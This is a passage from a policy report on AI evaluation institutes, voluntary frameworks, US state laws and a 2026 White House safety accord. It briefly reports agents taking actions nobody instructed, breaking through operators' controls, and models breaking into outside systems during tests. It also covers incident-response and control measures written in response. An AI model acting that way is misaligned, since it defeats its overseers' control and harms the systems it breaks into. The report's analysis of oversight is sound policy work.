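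According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST, however, wrote in February 2026 that the US centre takes part in the network to promote practices that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The US administration had already removed the word "safety" from the centre's name, so it probably found a network about measurement easier to support than one about safety.

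Members divide the work by topic. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results will inform, and Canada's addressed how much evaluators should disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the EU AI Office's Safety Unit as another contributor to the series. Early in 2026, UK AISI reported that members agreed evaluators should test complete systems but had not settled on how to do it.

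A NIST draft can influence other guidance before it is final. In July 2026, the network, abbreviated NAAIMES, issued its first full guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). It built the document on existing guidance, most notably AI 800-2, a draft on which NIST had closed comments less than four months earlier. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, now presents the network's guidance to evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. Australian evaluators may therefore be following advice that NIST could still change.

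China is not a member of the network, although CAISI has repeatedly evaluated open-weight models from Chinese companies. Those companies can use the network's guidance, but neither they nor their government helped write it.

### Criticisms and replies

Some critics think the US centre is too close to politicians. ABC News reported that they fear the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Z.ai released in mid-August, so publication did not stop completely.

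Supporters reply that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. Closer ties may well help the centre influence government decisions, but they do little for readers of its guidance, who can't tell whether a report is missing because the results were bad or because the centre lacked staff. The centre could adopt a fixed rule on which results it publishes and when. US car safety regulators publish their crash-test data, including results that manufacturers dislike.

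CAISI and UK AISI both depend on companies for access to models, which is a problem because a developer can refuse access or stop cooperating. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, which could mean that it values independent testing or that it finds the centre easy to deal with. The main argument for voluntary agreements is that they have worked. Companies have handed over unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which they might resist doing for a regulator. But a company has most reason to withhold a model when it expects a bad result. A legal duty to provide access would cover those cases, and the institutes could keep voluntary agreements for research that goes beyond what the law requires.

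The centre's focus on security leaves out many ordinary harms. Its remit directs evaluators to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so it is unlikely to help the bank with misquoted charges or poor answers in Spanish. But a centre with $10 million has to be selective, and it makes sense to choose subjects where secret information and access to unreleased models matter most. Leaving the rest to the Information Technology Laboratory is reasonable if the laboratory has the freedom and staff to cover it.

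Another difficulty is that a risk may become "demonstrable" only after something has gone wrong. The October 2026 practices for agent incidents cover cases where an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed and breaks through its operator's controls. gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they also cover near misses, where such an incident was a foreseeable or imminent danger. The guidance is useful, but it came out after models from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests.

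Those practices are also the best counterexample to the complaint that institutes work too slowly. NIST and its partner agencies issued them about three months after the breach of Hugging Face became public. They were probably quicker to write because they are a short list tied to an existing framework. Slower drafting gives commenters time to find real faults, as they did in the first draft of AI 800-1. NIST could get some of both benefits by publishing short interim guidance with an expiry date while it works on the longer text.

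Finally, institutes may duplicate the work of standards bodies such as ISO, which has its own AI committee. Within about 18 months, NIST produced a draft on benchmarks, a draft on the TEVV-Athlon and an outline for a testing standard, and it also contributed to the network's guidance. NIST responds that its documents are preparatory work for formal standards, and that it adjusted the Zero Drafts topics to avoid existing projects. A 2026 NIST report also sketches a way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve aims such as promoting innovation and reducing harm, which could eventually show whether the extra documents are worthwhile.

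The overlap is a bigger problem for the bank, whose staff may have time to read only one of the four testing documents, than for a specialist evaluator, who can read them all and take what is useful from each. NIST could help the bank's staff by listing on a single page who each document is for, which parts are still in draft, and which parts it expects a standards body to replace.

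## Why organisations follow voluntary guidance, and what it achieves

NIST cannot make anyone follow its guidance. Organisations usually follow it because someone they depend on, such as a customer, an examiner or a judge, may ask whether they have, and that person decides what counts as proof.

| Route | Who asks | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | The agency buying the system | Test results, known limits and monitoring duties, often written into the contract |
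| Supervision | Bank or insurance examiners | A list of systems, governance records and details of the riskiest systems |
| Legal defence | A state attorney general, then a court | Proof that the company meets the conditions in the statute |
| Reasonable care | A court hearing a negligence claim | Records from before the harm, which experts compare with common practice |
| Certification | An accredited auditor | Policies, risk assessments and samples of records |
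| Insurance | The insurer | Answers on an application form, which can cost the customer its cover if they are false |
| Public pledge | Journalists, investors and voters | Whatever the company publishes |

### Buyers, examiners, auditors and judges

A large buyer can make voluntary guidance a condition of sale. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. A company that sells AI assistants to both agencies and banks will probably keep one set of test records for all customers, so the banks may also benefit from the agencies' requirements.

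Examiners have more leverage than most buyers, because a company can't choose a different examiner. US bank examiners have the OCC's framework, and insurance supervisors in 12 states have been piloting their own tool. According to the law firm Fenwick, the tool has four exhibits, covering how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and their data. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) planned to adopt it in November 2026, after a pilot from March to September. An earlier NAIC draft offered the governance exhibit as either a narrative or a checklist. A checklist makes insurers easier to compare, but a narrative is more likely to show whether managers understand their own systems.

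An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The auditor examines how an organisation runs its AI programme, so a bank whose AI assistant misquotes charges every day could still pass if it records the errors and has a process for correcting them. A customer who wants to know the error rate has to ask for it separately.

Insurance has so far been a weaker source of pressure. An insurer could charge the bank less for following a framework, but it would need to know how much the framework reduces claims to set the discount, and there is little claims history. Rating agencies are cautious too. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave the commissioners a presentation on AI governance, but its speaker stressed that this did not change its rating criteria, according to the NAIC's minutes (2026).

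If a customer sues a bank for negligence, a US court considers whether the bank took reasonable care. Following common practice helps show that it did, but does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although the industry had not generally adopted them. A bank could likewise follow the AI RMF and still lose if it left out a cheap and obvious safeguard, such as a second login. A customer's lawyer could also cite the framework against a bank that ignored it.

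### What federal agencies have to do

The federal government has turned similar practices into rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, broadly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

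Agencies had a year to put seven minimum practices in place for these systems: testing each system before use, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training its operators, providing human oversight, offering people a way to appeal, and seeking feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum contains no pass mark for the tests, so two agencies could apply very different standards to similar systems.

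Agencies have struggled with such deadlines before. By the time the deadline in an earlier version of the rules arrived in December 2024, OMB had given agencies up to a year longer for many of the affected systems. Agencies also report their own progress in public inventories of their AI systems. An entry can show that an agency claims to have assessed a system's impact, but not whether the assessment was any good. GAO's review of agencies' risk assessments showed that this difference matters.

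### A narrow defence in Texas

States can reward companies for following a framework by giving them a defence in court, as Texas did in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a company can avoid liability under the law either by discovering a violation through testing or by substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

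The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* gives companies only a narrow legal reason to follow a framework. A defendant avoids liability if it discovers the violation itself in one of several ways, and only one of these, an internal review process, requires a framework. A company relying on internal review must substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Following a framework is not enough if someone else finds the violation first, and a company that finds it through red-team testing has the defence without one.

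The defence also applies to few of the harms that risk management usually covers. Most of the Act's prohibitions for private companies require intent, such as those on deploying AI in order to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage crime. The bank does not break any of them when its assistant misquotes a charge. Companies usually know their own intentions without an internal review, so the defence will probably matter most when an employee has misused a system without the management's knowledge.

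The state attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation costs up to $40,000 a day. The law presumes that the company used reasonable care, so the state must prove otherwise. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, data, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. The bank would already have most of this information if it had worked through Map and Measure.

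"Substantially complies" will be hard to apply because many of the Profile's suggested actions suit only some systems, and the Act does not define how many are enough. Because the Act refers to the most recent version of the Profile, NIST could also change what Texas companies have to do without a vote in Texas.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies a stronger reason to adopt a framework. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to manage risk and assess impacts. Dhiman notes that the law recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, in which a defendant avoids liability by proving certain facts.

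Companies got little use out of it. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" even when he signed the law, and industry pushed hard for changes. After Elon Musk's company x.AI sued, the state attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay to its own.

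The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duties on risk management and impact assessment. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. None of these duties refers to a risk management framework.

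A credit-scoring system at the bank would be covered. The assistant would probably not be, provided that the bank intends it only to give information and has a policy against using its answers in such decisions. The required evidence has also changed, and companies must now keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years. A company that adopted the AI RMF only for the Colorado defence has lost that benefit, though it can reuse its version records.

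### The White House accord

Companies can also make public commitments. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced the first ones on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

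| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Judge independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
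| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers are sensible because each can catch failures in the one before it. For example, if the team that writes a control also tests it, an auditor may notice that the tests are too easy. But the companies have promised only to hire an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The wording on boards is weaker still, since each company "will aim" to have its committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

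The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates replied that this is different from enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". A signatory might still face consequences under existing law, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about its practices.

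It is also hard to tell how much the accord will change. Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A company can therefore report an existing control under the accord even if that control has already failed.

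Public opinion gives the companies some reason to do more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But if the auditors' reports stay private, the public can't tell a company that gave its auditor a week and a few documents from one that opened its systems for months. The companies could fix this by publishing each audit's scope, the auditor's access and the main findings.

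### Early access to models, and whether it amounts to licensing

*What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes the two main parts of the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to strengthen their own cybersecurity, and it directs the government to set up a voluntary process through which developers of the most advanced models can give it access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute to rely on, and the order invokes none.

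On 12 June the government used a different power, applying export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to withdraw them until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. PYMNTS reported that the administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners.

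Critics conclude that the order works as a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has good reason to offer early access, even if doing so is formally voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because the government acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

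A developer breaks no law by declining to share its models with government testers, but it takes a serious risk if the government can block a release by other means. The action against Anthropic rested on export controls, which the government already had. Some developers may still share their models willingly, because government testers can find flaws they missed.

Applicants for a licence at least know what they have to do. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, had already complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Developers that have seen the framework may know how to satisfy it, but a smaller company that has not seen it cannot follow it or show that it complies.

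### How many organisations use the frameworks

These pressures could lead more organisations to adopt a framework without making them apply it well, and even applying it well might not reduce harm. Researchers therefore need to measure adoption, quality of application and harm separately.

The evidence on adoption is poor, even though adoption should be the easiest thing to measure. NIST does not certify organisations under the AI RMF, so there is no register of certified users. Dhiman calls the framework "widely adopted" but gives no figures, because the paper analyses documents. Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to count because accredited bodies issue the certificates, though a certificate may cover only part of a company.

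Companies that sell governance software or advice also publish adoption figures, and they gain if a customer believes its competitors are ahead. Monitaur, for example, warns that a US guideline on model risk leaves banks "exposed" because it excludes generative AI and agents, and offers products to fill that gap. The warning may be fair, but Monitaur is not a neutral source on how many banks are prepared.

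Low response rates can distort a survey badly. Suppose a vendor writes to 10,000 companies, 500 reply, and 60% of those say they use the AI RMF. Companies that use it are more likely to be interested enough to answer. If only 10% of the others use it, the true figure is:

(0.05 × 60%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 12.5%.

The vendor's headline figure would be almost five times too high. An adoption figure is of little use unless its publisher states who was asked, how many replied, and what the question was. A bank that has only read the summary and a bank that has documented all 72 outcomes could both answer yes to "Do you use the AI RMF?"

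In 2023, Schuett and colleagues at GovAI asked 92 specialists about 50 possible safety practices for leading AI developers, and 51 (55%) replied. Almost all agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. The survey is evidence of what specialists recommend, but it does not show how many developers follow the recommendations.

### Whether organisations do the work well

Researchers have better evidence on quality, because they can grade the documents that organisations produce. GAO graded federal agencies' documents and SaferAI graded companies' safety frameworks, and both found large gaps. A survey of adoption would have counted all these organisations as successes, because they had produced the documents.

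In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues also graded 16 AI companies on eight voluntary commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023. The average score was a little over half, although OpenAI scored 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Like SaferAI's grades, the scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, but outsiders still could not confirm that many of the companies had kept their promises. The new accord could have the same problem, since it too depends largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

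### Whether harm falls

Nobody appears to have published a study showing that organisations following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 cause less harm than similar organisations that do not. NIST's planned evaluation of the AI RMF could eventually provide such evidence for that framework.

There is some evidence from older industries. In the late 1980s US chemical companies created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments that at first had no outside audits or serious penalties. King and Lenox found in 2000 that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Potoski and Prakash found in 2005 that US plants with ISO 14001 certificates, which require outside audits of environmental management, cut their emissions more than plants without them. The contrast supports the accord's emphasis on external auditors and gives a reason to worry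 about its lack of penalties, though pollution differs from AI in many ways and neither study was an experiment.

Both studies were possible because US law requires many factories to report their toxic emissions to a public register. AI has no equivalent.

A direct study would still be feasible. Suppose 100 banks use similar assistants, and each bank has one accidental disclosure every three years on average. Fifty of the banks then adopt a framework that halves the rate. Over three years, researchers would expect about 25 disclosures among the adopters and 50 among the rest. They would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about one in three if they stopped after a year.

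The researchers would have to choose at random which banks adopt the framework first, because careful banks might volunteer first if left to choose. They would also have to look for disclosures in the same way at every bank. Banks with better monitoring find more of their own mistakes, so a framework that worked could otherwise appear to increase harm.

### Preparing for law or delaying it

Voluntary guidance can make later laws easier to write. Lawmakers in Texas and Colorado could name existing frameworks instead of inventing their own, and companies that already use such a framework have less to change when a law takes effect. The accord's signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. According to The News International, state and federal drafts already include internal controls and outside auditors. If auditors spend 2027 working out how to test a model's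 controls, legislators will have a much better idea of what they can reasonably require.

The opposing argument is that a pledge removes the pressure to legislate. A company can tell lawmakers that it already has a safety team and an auditor, and lawmakers may turn to other problems before anyone knows whether the team or the auditor is effective. Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves, so the accord fits a policy of avoiding regulation. Companies that help write the voluntary text may also keep out anything they would not want in a law.

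Colorado's experience gives each side some support. The voluntary frameworks made the 2024 law easier to write, but companies were still not convinced that they could manage its duties. Critics had little evidence of the duties' benefits to weigh against the costs, partly because nobody had measured whether the frameworks reduced harm.

Voluntary guidance is more likely to lead to good law if companies have to publish a record of how it worked. An accord with published audits would give legislators examples of controls that failed and estimates of what better ones cost. Without published audits, legislators in 2028 would know that six companies had hired auditors, but not whether the auditors had found any problems. The accord could also set a deadline for Congress to review the results.
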